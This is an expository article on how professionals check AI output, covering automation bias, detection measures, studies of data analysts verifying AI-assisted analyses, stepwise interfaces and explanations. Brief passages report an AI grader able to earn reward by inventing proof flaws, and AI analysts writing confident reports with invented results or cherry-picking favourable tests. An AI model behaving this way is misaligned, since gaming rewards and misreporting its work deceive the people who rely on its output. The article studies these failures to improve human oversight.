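# How professionals validate AI output step by step

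## What validating AI output means and how it is studied

Validation means deciding whether an AI system's output is correct and fit for its purpose. It is the job of anyone who passes on AI output under their own name, such as an analyst who sends a forecast to management, a doctor who signs a drafted note, or a developer who adds generated code to a product. A correct output can still be unfit for its purpose. For example, a revenue figure may be arithmetically right but useless to the board because the AI tool used the calendar year and the board works by financial year. A single act of validation is commonly called a check, and an output may get several checks or none.

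The problem of deciding when to rely on a machine's output is older than today's AI. Psychologists studied how far pilots relied on automatic systems in aircraft cockpits, and medical researchers took up the problem when hospitals introduced software that advises on diagnoses and prescriptions. In most of that work, a machine gave one recommendation and a person accepted or rejected it. Current AI systems also carry out tasks with many steps, where an early mistake can carry through to a polished chart or report. Many of these tools display their steps so that people can follow them. The central question in the study of how professionals validate AI output is whether this helps people find errors or only makes a wrong result look sound.

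### Basic terms

An intermediate result is what one step of a task produces and a later step uses. Suppose an analyst at a retail chain asks an AI tool for average spending per customer. The tool removes duplicate customers, joins the cleaned list to the sales records, and divides total spending by the number of customers. The cleaned list and the joined table are both intermediate results. If the join drops every customer who paid by gift card, the average will be wrong but still look like an ordinary number.

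An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several actions with tools to reach a goal. For example, a coding agent told to repair a faulty login page may search the program, edit three files, run the tests and edit again without further instruction. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) used much the same definition when they recruited software developers for interviews. They did not count programs that only auto-complete code.

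An agent's trace is the record it shows of its plan, actions, reasons and intermediate results. For the login page, the trace might list the files the agent opened, the commands it ran, the tests that failed and a sentence explaining why it changed the password routine. That sentence is also AI output, and the agent can give a wrong explanation for a correct edit or a persuasive one for an incorrect edit.

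Explainable AI refers to methods and research meant to help people understand why an AI system gave an output. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) distinguish local explanations, which concern one recommendation, from global ones, which concern the whole model. For a hospital tool that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, a local explanation might show that low blood pressure contributed most to one patient's warning. A global explanation might list the measurements that most affect its warnings across all patients, or describe the records the developers used to train the model.

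Overreliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong, as when a lawyer files a brief that cites a case the AI invented. Under-reliance means rejecting an output that is correct. Both terms depend only on whether the decision was right, so a lawyer who never checks citations has not overrelied when the citations happen to be real.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It leads to errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) takes this distinction from earlier human factors research. For example, a pharmacist makes an error of commission by replacing a suitable drug because of a mistaken software alert, and an error of omission by dispensing a dangerous combination without checking it because no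 alert appeared. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes both patterns in aviation and monitoring, and cites evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted medical diagnosis.

Automation bias is one of several causes of overreliance. People also accept wrong outputs because they looked for errors and found none, or because they lack the knowledge to recognize them. To isolate the bias, researchers therefore need to know what the person thought before seeing the output. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, adopts an earlier proposal to count the cases in which someone first judges correctly and then switches to a wrong output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias.

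### Three uses of "process orientation"

Writers on AI use "process orientation" to describe people, tools and training methods, so readers can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

Procedure-oriented checking means examining how a result was produced. An accountant does this by reading the formulas in an AI-built spreadsheet. In data-oriented checking, the accountant would inspect the figures themselves.

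When the phrase describes a tool, it means that the design follows the user's own steps. Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, call this process-oriented support, in which the AI helps with parts of a person's reasoning instead of giving them a finished answer to accept or reject. A tool that displays a very long trace still doesn't offer this support if the user only approves the result at the end.

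In AI training, process orientation means rewarding each reasoning step instead of only the final answer, which researchers call process supervision. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two methods on grade-school math problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. The rates of wrong final answers were similar. But among solutions that reached the right answer, 12.4% contained a faulty step in the best model that learned directly from final answers, against 3.8% in the best process-based one. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human labels on single steps of harder problems. A model trained on those labels to choose among many candidate solutions picked a correct one for 78.2% of the test problems, and clearly outperformed a model trained on final answers. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao,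 Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade whole proofs for rigour, since a right answer can rest on bad reasoning. The grader could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right low mark while inventing the flaws, so they trained another model to judge whether the reported flaws existed. All three studies concern how models learn, and only studies of people can show whether a person who reads the steps will find the mistakes in them.

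### How researchers measure checking

The most direct measure is the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that the checker recognises as wrong. It needs a companion, the share of correct outputs that the checker wrongly rejects, because anyone can reach a perfect detection rate by rejecting everything. Overall accuracy, the share of all accept-or-reject decisions that are right, merges the two and can mislead badly. Imagine 100 AI-drafted invoices, of which 10 are wrong, and three reviewers:

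| Reviewer | Wrong invoices caught (of 10) | Correct invoices rejected (of 90) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Ben rejects readily | 8 | 9 | 89% |
| Cleo rejects only on strong evidence | 5 | 2 | 93% |

Ana catches none of the ten errors, yet she has higher accuracy than Ben, who catches eight. Cleo has the highest accuracy, but whether she is the best reviewer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a missed error does ten times the harm of a needless rejection, Ana's decisions do 100 units of harm, Cleo's 52 and Ben's 29.

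Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, address the same problem in tests for job candidates who may use an AI assistant. They define a task's AI floor as the success rate of a candidate who simply submits the assistant's answer. The higher the floor, the less you can learn about the person from the score. Ana's 90% is such a floor, since it measures the invoices rather than her. They recommend estimating the floor by simulation before anyone takes the test.

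Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology concerned with telling a signal from background noise, offers a way to separate skill from strictness. Let H be the hit rate, here the share of wrong invoices caught, and F the false alarm rate, the share of correct invoices rejected. Z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

- sensitivity, d′ = Z(H) − Z(F), is the ability to tell wrong from right;
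- the criterion, c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)], is the amount of evidence a person wants before raising an alarm.

Ben's sensitivity is about 2.1 and Cleo's is 2.0, so they are nearly equal in skill, but their criteria are 0.2 and 1.0. Cleo lets more errors through mainly because she needs more evidence before she objects, and an employer might change that with an instruction. Low sensitivity is harder to fix. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight that also treats monitoring as signal detection, success depends partly on whether signs of trouble are accessible in time and partly on whether the overseer can notice them. A low detection rate can therefore result from the display as well as from the person looking at it.

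*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an experiment in which 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, others saw an AI recommendation set to be right 70% of the time, and one group could explore the evidence with AI help but got no recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations accepted a theme on less evidence than people working alone. The shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation: c, a measure of how much evidence people required, fell by 0.34, compared with 0.19 for the recommendation alone. People who explored without a recommendation required roughly as much evidence as those without AI, but took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per judgement compared with 28.9 for the recommendation alone. Because participants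 were judging whether a theme was present, not whether the AI was wrong, the experiment measures how advice changes a whole judgement and only indirectly measures how well people catch bad advice.

Researchers measure how long a check takes, because one that takes longer than doing the task by hand has little use at work. But a short time is ambiguous, since the checker may be an expert who saw the fault at once or someone who did not look. Researchers usually measure confidence by asking people how sure they are, and the answers are informative only when compared with whether those people were right. Someone who is equally sure of their good and bad decisions cannot use their confidence to tell which output to check again.

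Researchers have not settled on one set of measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found that 16 measured accuracy, 13 measured overreliance and only 8 measured under-reliance. Several studies counted how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer, but these counts mean little unless we also know whether the AI was right. In stricter designs, participants give their own answer before seeing the AI's advice. Researchers can then calculate how often participants who were initially right rejected wrong advice, and how often those who were initially wrong accepted correct advice. Twenty of the 22 studies used this order at least once. It suits a diagnosis or a yes-or-no judgement, but fits badly when an analyst hands a whole task to an agent, because there is no first answer to compare.

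### What each kind of study can show

Interviews can reveal the reasons behind how people check AI output, including what they worry about, which shortcuts they use, and when they stop checking. They cannot show what share of errors people catch, because people can't report errors they never noticed. The findings also depend on who agrees to be interviewed. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each, and 12 of them worked at the researchers' own company, partly because confidentiality agreements made people elsewhere reluctant to take part. They also asked what developers do before, during and after an agent's run, and acknowledge that this shaped the categories they found.

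Surveys reach far more people and can estimate how common a reported habit is. But they rely on self-report, and a respondent who ticks "I always check the sources" may mean a glance or an hour's reading. Peh and colleagues point out that believing one has a skill differs from having it, and they cite a review in which only 3 of 16 AI literacy scales tested performance.

Watching people at work corrects some of this, because an observer sees the interruptions, the quick questions to colleagues and the files that nobody opens. But the observer seldom knows which outputs were wrong, so a morning without corrections could mean that the output was flawless or that people missed errors. In think-aloud sessions, participants voice their thoughts as they work, which shows what they looked at and how they interpreted it. But talking may slow them down and make them more careful than usual, and they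 often don't mention practised habits.

Design probes are prototypes or mock-ups that researchers show people to draw out their reactions. For example, researchers might show lawyers a draft contract with a source beside every clause and ask what they would do with it. This is a good way to learn what users expect and where a design confuses them, but the fact that users like a feature is weak evidence that it would help anyone catch more errors.

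In experiments with planted errors, researchers insert or select known mistakes, so they know how many there were to find. If participants are randomly assigned to different versions of a tool, a difference in detection can also be attributed to the tool. These experiments are less realistic than ordinary work. Participants may know that their checking is being tested, the errors are limited to kinds the researchers thought of, and they are often far more frequent than at work. A detection rate measured where 30% of outputs are wrong may not hold in an office where 2% are. Estimates based on few errors are also imprecise. Someone who catches 8 of 10 planted errors could have a long-run detection rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Single-session studies also can't measure change over repeated use. Zhang and Reicherts report that overreliance grew over repeated use of an AI that gives finished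 recommendations, even when each session was short.

### Who the studies tested, and on what

The most serious doubt about the experiments concerns their participants and tasks. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed relied on lay people or crowd workers, who do small online jobs for pay, and that 7 simulated the AI. In a 2025 survey, Ziadeh and Knoche raised similar concerns. They attributed contradictory results in user studies of explainable AI to vague task descriptions, tasks without a working context, and too little testing with intended users. Only 12 of the 41 papers they reviewed tested a system with the domain experts it targeted. Just one reported how complex its task was, although complexity affects how much people rely on AI.

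Ziadeh and Knoche's best example is automation bias, for which they count nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine gave crowd workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all had experts do tasks from their own field. The evidence for bias in experts doing realistic tasks was much weaker. Ziadeh and Knoche infer that much of the reported bias may come from participants who had no reason to make an effort.

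That is plausible, but comparing finished studies cannot prove it. Many of the studies that found bias also asked for predictions about the future, which are harder than judgements about the present, so difficulty could account for part of the gap. Knowledge also does not protect people in every respect. In Benk and Miller's experiment, participants who knew more about the puzzles were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their knowledge did not affect how much evidence they required. They were lay people solving word puzzles, so the result does not apply directly to radiologists or auditors. Ziadeh and Knoche recommend repeating earlier studies with different groups of users, which would help separate the effect of expertise from that of the task.

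## How data analysts check an AI's procedure and its data

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2024), Gu, Shang and colleagues watched 22 professional analysts check an AI assistant's work. The analysts all worked at one large software company, and the mistakes in the material were ones that a commercial assistant had really made. Many earlier experiments used lay participants and simulated AI instead. The study has no comparison group because it was designed to describe how analysts check AI output, not to test which method works best.

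### How the study worked

Ten of the participants were program managers, four were software engineers, and only two had the title of data analyst or data scientist. Half of the participants did their analysis mainly in spreadsheets. Thirteen said they were at most somewhat comfortable with programming.

Gu and colleagues built a design probe that looked like a chat assistant with an extra panel for data. On the left, participants could read the assistant's plain-English explanation, its Python code, and its answer. The explanation was visible from the start, but they had to click to see the code. The right side showed the original table, the result, and an intermediate table for each major step. Participants could sort and filter these tables, and a summary tab charted the values in every column.

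To find realistic mistakes, the researchers started from 660 questions in ARCADE, a collection that data scientists wrote to test AI coding tools. They picked 50 that the model GPT-4 answered wrongly and gave them to Code Interpreter, OpenAI's 2023 data analysis assistant, which failed on 22. They then prepared a tutorial and ten tasks, including two that the assistant had answered correctly. Each participant did one to four tasks in about 40 minutes while thinking aloud.

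The researchers asked participants to imagine that an intern had given the assistant a dataset and a short prompt, and was unsure about the answer. Participants could read a fuller description of the goal, which the assistant had never received. The researchers didn't let them send the assistant further prompts, because writing prompts is a separate skill and every reply would have been another output to check. This made the sessions easier to compare, but it also kept participants from asking follow-up questions, as analysts do at work. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) watched 15 people analyse data with ChatGPT without this restriction. Of the participants' 301 prompts, 57 were attempts to check something.

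Two of the researchers then went through the screen recordings and divided each attempt at a task, from the first look to the verdict, into labelled stages. The labels recorded whether the analyst was focusing on the procedure or the data, whether they used the other in support, and when they noticed a possible problem. The researchers labelled the focus by the analyst's aim. Opening a table to confirm that a filter had worked counted as procedure-oriented, because the analyst was checking what the assistant did, while opening the same table to see whether the prices were believable counted as data-oriented. This coding produced 52 workflows with an average of 4.4 labels each.

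### The November returns example

Gu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the example of an online seller who wants to know how many different products bought in November were returned. An analyst asks the assistant how many items from November were returned, and it answers five, but the correct answer is two.

The error appears in the last step. The assistant keeps only the November orders with the status "Returned to Seller", which leaves two rows. Suppose they look like this:

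| Order date | Product code | Quantity | Order status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 November | A | 4 | Returned to Seller |
| 21 November | B | 1 | Returned to Seller |

The assistant then adds up the quantities and gets five units, although the seller wanted to count products. There are three places where the analyst could look for the mistake:

- **The explanation** might read: "I selected the November orders, kept those returned to the seller, and counted the items." From this the analyst can confirm the month and the status. But "items" is as ambiguous here as it was in the question, so a reader who has products in mind will find nothing wrong.
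- **The code** would end with something like `returned["quantity"].sum()`, which adds up units. To count different products it should end with `returned["sku"].nunique()`, since the `sku` column holds the product codes. An analyst who reads Python can find the error in this line, but someone who skims will see two sensible filters and a total.
- **The intermediate table** has two rows, so an answer of five looks odd even to someone who can't read code. The quantity column then explains where the five came from.

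Whether checking the table reveals the fault in the code depends on the numbers. If each order had been for one unit, the faulty code would have returned two, and nothing in the data would have looked wrong. The analyst might then reuse the code in December and get a wrong figure. Only reading the code would expose the fault. But reading it would not show that a clerk had entered some returns as "Sent back", which the filter would miss. Neither check can establish whether the seller wanted to count products or units, because that depends on what the figure is for.

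Of the four participants who received this task, the two who started with the procedure noticed a problem, and the two who started with the data did not. One of those who started with the data, a program manager who normally worked in spreadsheets, looked through the original orders and then used the assistant's explanation and code to work out what the result should be. The result matched, so the manager accepted it. The check was careful, but it compared the assistant's answer with an expectation based on the assistant's own reasoning.

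### Where analysts began and what they noticed

In 41 of the 52 workflows, analysts began with the procedure. They usually wanted to understand the main steps before confirming details such as column names and filters. On 31 occasions, an analyst noticed a possible problem but had not yet confirmed an error. On 17 of these, the analyst checked the data next, and in 13 of those 17 they had been checking the procedure until then. For example, one software engineer was checking a list of the five top-rated Nivea products when they realised that the assistant had not considered the separate brand "Nivea Men". They then filtered the original table by brand to see which products were missing.

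Participants may have preferred to start with the procedure partly because the probe showed them the explanation first. They were also reviewing someone else's analysis of unfamiliar data. An analyst who has worked with the same sales table for years might well look at the result first and read the procedure only if a number seems wrong.

Gu and colleagues do not report a detection rate, but their appendix lists the stages of every workflow, so a rough count is possible:

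| Assistant's mistake | Workflows | Analyst noticed a possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Misread the data (3 tasks) | 14 | 13 |
| Calculated wrongly (3 tasks, one of which also involved misread data) | 15 | 10 |
| Misread the question (2 tasks) | 10 | 5 |
| None (2 tasks) | 13 | 6 |

Analysts noticed a possible problem in 28 of the 39 workflows that contained an error (72%). They also noticed one in almost half of the workflows where the answer was correct, so noticing a possible problem doesn't necessarily mean finding a real one. The 72% rate is probably higher than it would be at work, because the tutorial included a deliberate warning example and most of the answers were wrong.

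Analysts missed some kinds of mistake more often than others, but the differences are only suggestive because each kind appeared in just two or three tasks. Analysts missed half of the cases in which the assistant misread the question. These mistakes are hard to see because the procedure is sensible and the result is a believable number. In one task, the assistant was supposed to find the time of day with the lowest average fare to Chennai, but it looked for the cheapest single flight. Three of the six analysts who checked this answer did not notice the mistake.

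Analysts who started with the procedure noticed a possible problem in 24 of 31 workflows that contained an error, compared with 4 of 8 for those who started with the data. It is unclear whether starting with the procedure is better or worse, because eight cases are too few for a comparison and the analysts chose where to begin.

### What each kind of checking can catch

Procedure-oriented checking is good at finding wrong operations, missing steps and steps in the wrong order. Two analysts saw from the explanation alone that the assistant had filtered a table of flights in the wrong order. Reading the procedure can also expose a misunderstanding of the data if the assistant states its assumptions. In a task about hotel rankings, the assistant said it assumed that a column named "2021" held each hotel's rank in that year. The assumption was wrong, and two analysts found the mistake without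 opening a table. Gu and colleagues observed that participants often noticed errors faster when the assistant stated such assumptions clearly.

Its weakness is that the reader tends to consider only what the assistant considered. A filter for the brand "Nivea" is valid code, but it doesn't show the reader that "Nivea Men" exists. The explanation may also differ from what the code does. In a task about the returns on Bollywood films, the assistant mentioned some bad budget figures but did not deal with them, so an analyst who read only the explanation could believe that it had.

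Checking the data can reveal problems the assistant overlooked, such as missing brands, impossible values and duplicated rows. It also lets analysts use what they know about the world. One analyst noticed that a list of Bollywood films included *Jurassic World*, and another doubted that a city would have 2,800 incoming flights in a day.

Results that are wrong but plausible can pass these tests. A finance manager checking the share of shows in each language and genre said that percentages adding up to 100 would be reassuring. The assistant had calculated the percentages along the wrong direction of the table, where they also add up to 100. The manager used only the data to check the result and finished without noticing a problem.

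Checking the procedure and checking the data therefore work best together, and most participants combined them. In 41 of the 52 workflows they used tables to help follow the procedure, and in 13 they used the explanation or code to help understand the data. One data scientist saw that more than five Nivea products had the top rating of 5, but the assistant's list of the best five included lower ratings. The data revealed the error but not its cause, so the data scientist traced the result back through the code.

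An intermediate table is more reliable than a description of the code because it shows what the code did, but it also contains the effects of every earlier mistake, so it is not fully independent evidence. If the assistant drops half the customers in step one, every later table will be consistent with that loss, and analysts can detect it only by checking the original data or a source outside the analysis. Some participants distrusted the intermediate tables and column summaries because they could not tell how the tool had produced them.

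### How programming background changed the checking

Professional programmers were more inclined to start with the code. One software engineer compared the work to a code review, and another wanted to go straight to the code "as a developer". Participants with a background in finance or large datasets tended to examine the tables more closely. A program manager with such a background focused on the data in both tasks.

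Participants could follow the procedure without knowing Python if they knew similar operations from elsewhere. A technical strategist who had never used Python planned the analysis in SQL, a database query language, and compared that plan with the assistant's explanation and code comments. Participants who could not follow the code relied more on the explanation or went back to the original data. Relying on the explanation is riskier because the reader then depends on the assistant's description of its own work.

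Being able to read code did not guarantee finding the error. The engineer who wanted to go straight to the code checked three faulty analyses and noticed a possible problem in only one. This is one person, and Gu and colleagues based their conclusions about participants' backgrounds on interviews and observation and did not test them statistically.

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026), a much larger survey, analysed 506 accounts from scientists who program, each describing one task they had done with AI. About 53% said they ran the code, 23% inspected its output and 19% read the code. Only 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% a review by another person. These proportions barely varied with years of programming experience.

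The two studies do not necessarily conflict. O'Brien and colleagues measured how long people had programmed, whereas the differences among Gu's participants were mostly between people who worked in code and people who worked in spreadsheets. Gu's participants also received code that had already run, so they could not check it by running it. A scientist who wrote only "I ran it" in the survey may also have read the code.

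In data analysis, the fact that code runs is weak evidence that it is correct, since the faulty November code runs without an error message. One scientist in the survey used a stronger check, running the generated code on two small invented data files for which the right answer was obvious. For the November question, an analyst could invent a single returned order for ten units of one product. The answer should be one, but the assistant's code would give ten. Even people who can't read the code can use this test, as long as they think of a case in which the possible meanings of the question give different answers.

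O'Brien and colleagues found no reliable link between respondents' confidence in their evaluations and which checks they reported or how many. Respondents' confidence was more closely related to their trust in the tool and in their own ability to do the task without it.

### Interfaces that split an analysis into steps

If analysts need to connect the procedure with the data, a tool could present both together in small pieces. Kazemitabaar and colleagues built two such tools. The Stepwise version showed the assistant's assumptions for one step, let the user edit them, and then produced the code and tables for that step before moving on. In the November example, the user might see the assumption "the number of items is the sum of quantity" and correct it before the assistant wrote any code. The Phasewise version showed all the assumptions for the whole task, then a plan, then the code.

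The researchers compared both tools with an ordinary chat interface. Eighteen people proficient in Python each did six tasks, two with each tool. Every task contained two traps, such as inconsistent spelling or extreme values, and the AI had failed all ten trial runs of each task on every tool. The experimenter told participants that finding mistakes was their responsibility.

Participants felt more in control with the two new tools and found checking easier. Yet in 31 of the 108 attempts they said they had finished while errors remained: 13 times with the chat interface, 10 with Phasewise and 8 with Stepwise. Neither these counts nor success and completion time differed significantly between the tools. The numbers favour the stepwise design, and a study of 18 people could easily miss a moderate benefit, but so far there is much better evidence that the design makes people feel in control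 than that it helps them catch errors. Because the AI's first answer was always wrong, the study also can't show whether the tools led people to reject correct work.

Participants' comments suggest why small steps might have mixed effects. Several said that working in steps made them think about unusual cases. But one felt less need for validation because they had already inspected every step. Inspecting each step can catch errors within it, but every step can look right even when the analysis as a whole answers the wrong question. Phasewise had a different problem, since participants felt overwhelmed by how much information it displayed.

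The most popular addition was a side panel where users could ask questions about the data without interrupting the main task. Participants used it 82 times, about three quarters of them to understand the data and its limits. The steps were less useful when the code went directly to the final answer or overwrote its own tables, because this left no intermediate results to inspect. Some participants asked the AI to add intermediate tables just to check them. *WaitGPT* (2024) addresses this problem by turning the code into a live diagram of data operations that users can inspect and change.

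More recent tools apply the same idea to agents. Chen, Tong and colleagues (*MUSE*, 2026) tested a second AI agent that monitors a data science agent, organises its trace into stages, and attaches warnings to suspicious steps. Users can click a warning to ask for an explanation, choose a repair or have the tool write a check. Fifteen people each did two tasks, such as predicting which customers would cancel a subscription. Five worked from the agent's raw trace, five had layered summaries with warnings, and five used the full tool.

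Each group with warnings produced a correct analysis in nine of ten attempts, compared with five of ten for the group with the raw trace. The full tool had no further effect on success, but average confidence in the results was 5.8 with it and 2.6 with summaries and warnings alone. The higher confidence may have been justified, since nearly all the results were right and the less confident group may have been too doubtful. But the tool might raise confidence just as much when the results are wrong, and one failure in each group is too few to rule this out.

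Participants most readily fixed problems of method, such as testing a model on only one split of the data. They seldom acted on warnings that required them to interpret the data, although the most common warning, at 56% of the total, was that the agent had made an unchecked assumption about what the data contained. An AI model generated the warnings, and not all of them were confirmed mistakes. A tool can flag a doubtful assumption about a column, but someone who knows the data has to decide whether it is true.

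### Which findings may have aged

The assistants that Gu and Kazemitabaar studied date from 2023 and early 2024, and their error rates are a poor guide to those of current assistants. Gu and colleagues chose most of their questions because GPT-4 had failed on them, and newer models would probably answer many correctly. The kinds of errors have changed too. Chen and colleagues found that agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rarely crashed or wrote invalid code, but did produce results that looked complete while resting on questionable assumptions or inappropriate data processing. Code that runs without errors is therefore even weaker evidence of a correct analysis than it was in 2023.

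Models will probably continue to misread questions. A better model might ask whether "items" means products or units, but no model can reliably infer a purpose that nobody has stated. Newer agents also make mistakes of judgement that Gu's study did not cover, since it dealt mainly with filtering, joining and summarising tables. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) describes agents reading too much into statistically insignificant estimates and relying on whichever test gave the most favourable result. Because every number in such an analysis can be correct, the analyst has to ask which other tests the agent ran.

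Some agents report numbers that they never calculated. In pilot runs for *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), some AI analysts wrote confident reports with invented results, and others recalled published findings instead of analysing the dataset. The data analyst has to check the reported figures against the code's output, because neither reading the report nor looking for implausible values in the data would expose these failures. This check becomes more important with long agent runs.

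The finding that analysts tend to begin with the procedure may be the most out of date. Gu's participants could read the whole procedure in a few minutes, but an agent may now work through dozens of steps and follow several lines of analysis at once. For *AdaLens*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) worked for six months with three researchers who use such agents. One complained that the tools emphasise the final report and make intermediate steps cumbersome to trace, and another had to ask explicitly for scripts and intermediate files to inspect later. When Chen and colleagues observed seven data scientists using current tools, three did not inspect each intermediate step and relied on the tool unless an output seemed wrong. Analysts who work this way start with the result, so they will read the procedure behind a wrong but plausible number only if something else makes them doubt it.

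## Explanations and displayed reasoning as aids to checking

Many AI tools show an explanation with each answer, such as a list of reasons, a highlighted passage or a written chain of steps. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that these explanations rarely help people notice wrong answers, although designers often assume they do. In Fok and Weld's view, an explanation improves a joint decision by a person and an AI only to the extent that it lets the person confirm the answer with clearly less effort than solving the task from scratch. They think it matters much less how well the explanation describes the AI's own reasoning.

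Fok and Weld's test of improvement is complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Beating the unaided person is not enough, because someone working with a more accurate AI can do that by accepting every answer. Fok and Weld tabulated 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies. In 24 of them, the explanation did not let people confirm the answer. There was no complementary performance in 21 of these. In the other three, the pair outperformed both the person and the AI, but pairs also did so when people saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores. In all five tests where people could confirm the answer from the explanation, the pair did better than either alone. However, five is a small number, and Fok and Weld already had the published results when they classified the explanations.

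### An answer that is easy to confirm and one that is not

Suppose an AI tool reports that a large maze has a route to the north exit. With only that answer, a person must solve the maze or trust the tool. If the tool also draws the route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check.

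Even here, the check is conclusive only when the drawn route is valid. If the line crosses a wall, that route is invalid, but another might exist. The check also depends on the question. A valid route to one exit doesn't show which of three exits is nearest, and Fok and Weld predict that the tool would have to draw the shortest route to each.

Suppose the tool labels a film review as positive and highlights the phrases that most influenced it, which praise the special effects and the theme. Those phrases are in the review and are positive, but the reviewer goes on to complain about the characters and concludes that the film was terrible. The person checking the label can discover this only by reading the whole review, which is the original task. The highlights save no time and may make the wrong label look well supported.

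Highlighting works much better for a factual question, such as where Albert Einstein was born. One highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm that it was Ulm. A kind of explanation that helps with one question can therefore be useless for another.

When answers are easy to confirm, even a poor AI can help. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies pictures correctly 80% of the time, working with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, they accept those answers and do the rest alone. Their expected accuracy is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82, slightly better than the 0.80 they would get alone. The calculation assumes that the person never makes a mistake when confirming, and that the AI is no more likely to be right on the pictures the person finds easy.

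Many professional questions are more like the film review than the maze. A patient's file can't prove that they will return to hospital within a month, and a contract can't prove that the deal is wise. For advice of this kind, *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) proposes varying the question and recording when the model's recommendation reverses. For example, if a slightly lower rent reverses the advice to close a shop, a manager might look into the rent before deciding. But a recommendation that stays the same every time can still be bad.

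### What a check is worth

Even an easy check isn't always worth making. A check pays for itself when

c < p × d × L

where c is its cost, p is the probability that the output is wrong, d is the check's detection rate and L is the loss avoided by catching an error. Suppose an AI tool drafts a weekly stock report that is wrong 5% of the time. A check catches 70% of the errors, and each one it catches saves 60 minutes of rework. The check is worth up to 0.05 × 0.70 × 60 = 2.1 minutes. A one-minute check saves time on average, while a five-minute check costs more than it saves. If an error would cause 40 hours of rework, the limit rises to 84 minutes.

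An explanation can make the check faster, for instance by placing the source beside each figure. It can raise the detection rate by making errors more visible, or lower it by making the reader less suspicious. If persuasive reasons cut the detection rate in the stock report example from 70% to 40%, the check is worth only 1.2 minutes.

The simple rule leaves out false alarms. If the check leads someone to reject 5% of the correct reports, and each rejection wastes 20 minutes, false alarms add an average of 0.95 minutes per report and reduce the value of the original check from 2.1 minutes to 1.15. People also rarely know how often a tool is wrong, and they are likely to underestimate it because they don't count the errors they missed.

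The rule also shows why accepting a wrong output isn't always careless. Fok and Weld object to calling reliance inappropriate just because the AI turned out to be wrong. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, the person should follow the AI when unsure, even though it will occasionally be wrong. Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by whether the person followed whichever party was more likely to be right, given what was known at the time.

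### Experiments on the cost of checking

How much people check seems to depend on how much effort it takes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments in which a total of 731 online participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved in pilot studies. When the AI was wrong, the route it gave as an explanation went through a wall.

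In the first experiment, 340 people saw either the suggestion alone or the suggestion with the route highlighted on the maze. The highlighting made no clear difference to overreliance on mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but reduced it on mazes of 50 by 50. This fits the idea that people weigh effort, because following a highlighted route saves little work in a small maze but a lot in a very large one.

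The researchers then replaced the line with written directions for the same route, such as "left, up, right". People accepted more wrong answers with the directions than with the line, and about as many as with no explanation. To use the directions, participants had to trace the route onto the maze word by word. So an explanation can contain everything needed for a check and still take too much work to help.

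In a smaller test, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. But a real tool could mark its mistake this way only if it could already detect it.

When 114 people worked on the largest mazes, they also accepted fewer wrong answers if each correct maze earned 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last experiment, people could give up part of a 100-credit payment to get an explanation. They gave up about 19 more credits for the highlighted route than for the written directions, so they placed more value on the explanation that was easier to check.

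These experiments support the claim that the effort required affects whether people check, but they made checking unusually easy. The participants had practised with feedback, and every wrong answer had an explanation with a visible mistake. In professional work, the explanation of a wrong answer can look faultless, as in the film review.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a large experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers from language models. Overreliance was lower when the answer cited sources or when a wrong explanation contained inconsistencies. Sources give readers something outside the answer to check, and readers may notice an inconsistency without doing any research.

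### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. In arithmetic, a reader can confirm the answer by checking these steps, because a correct calculation from the right numbers must give the right result. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the layout of the steps affects how well people check them.

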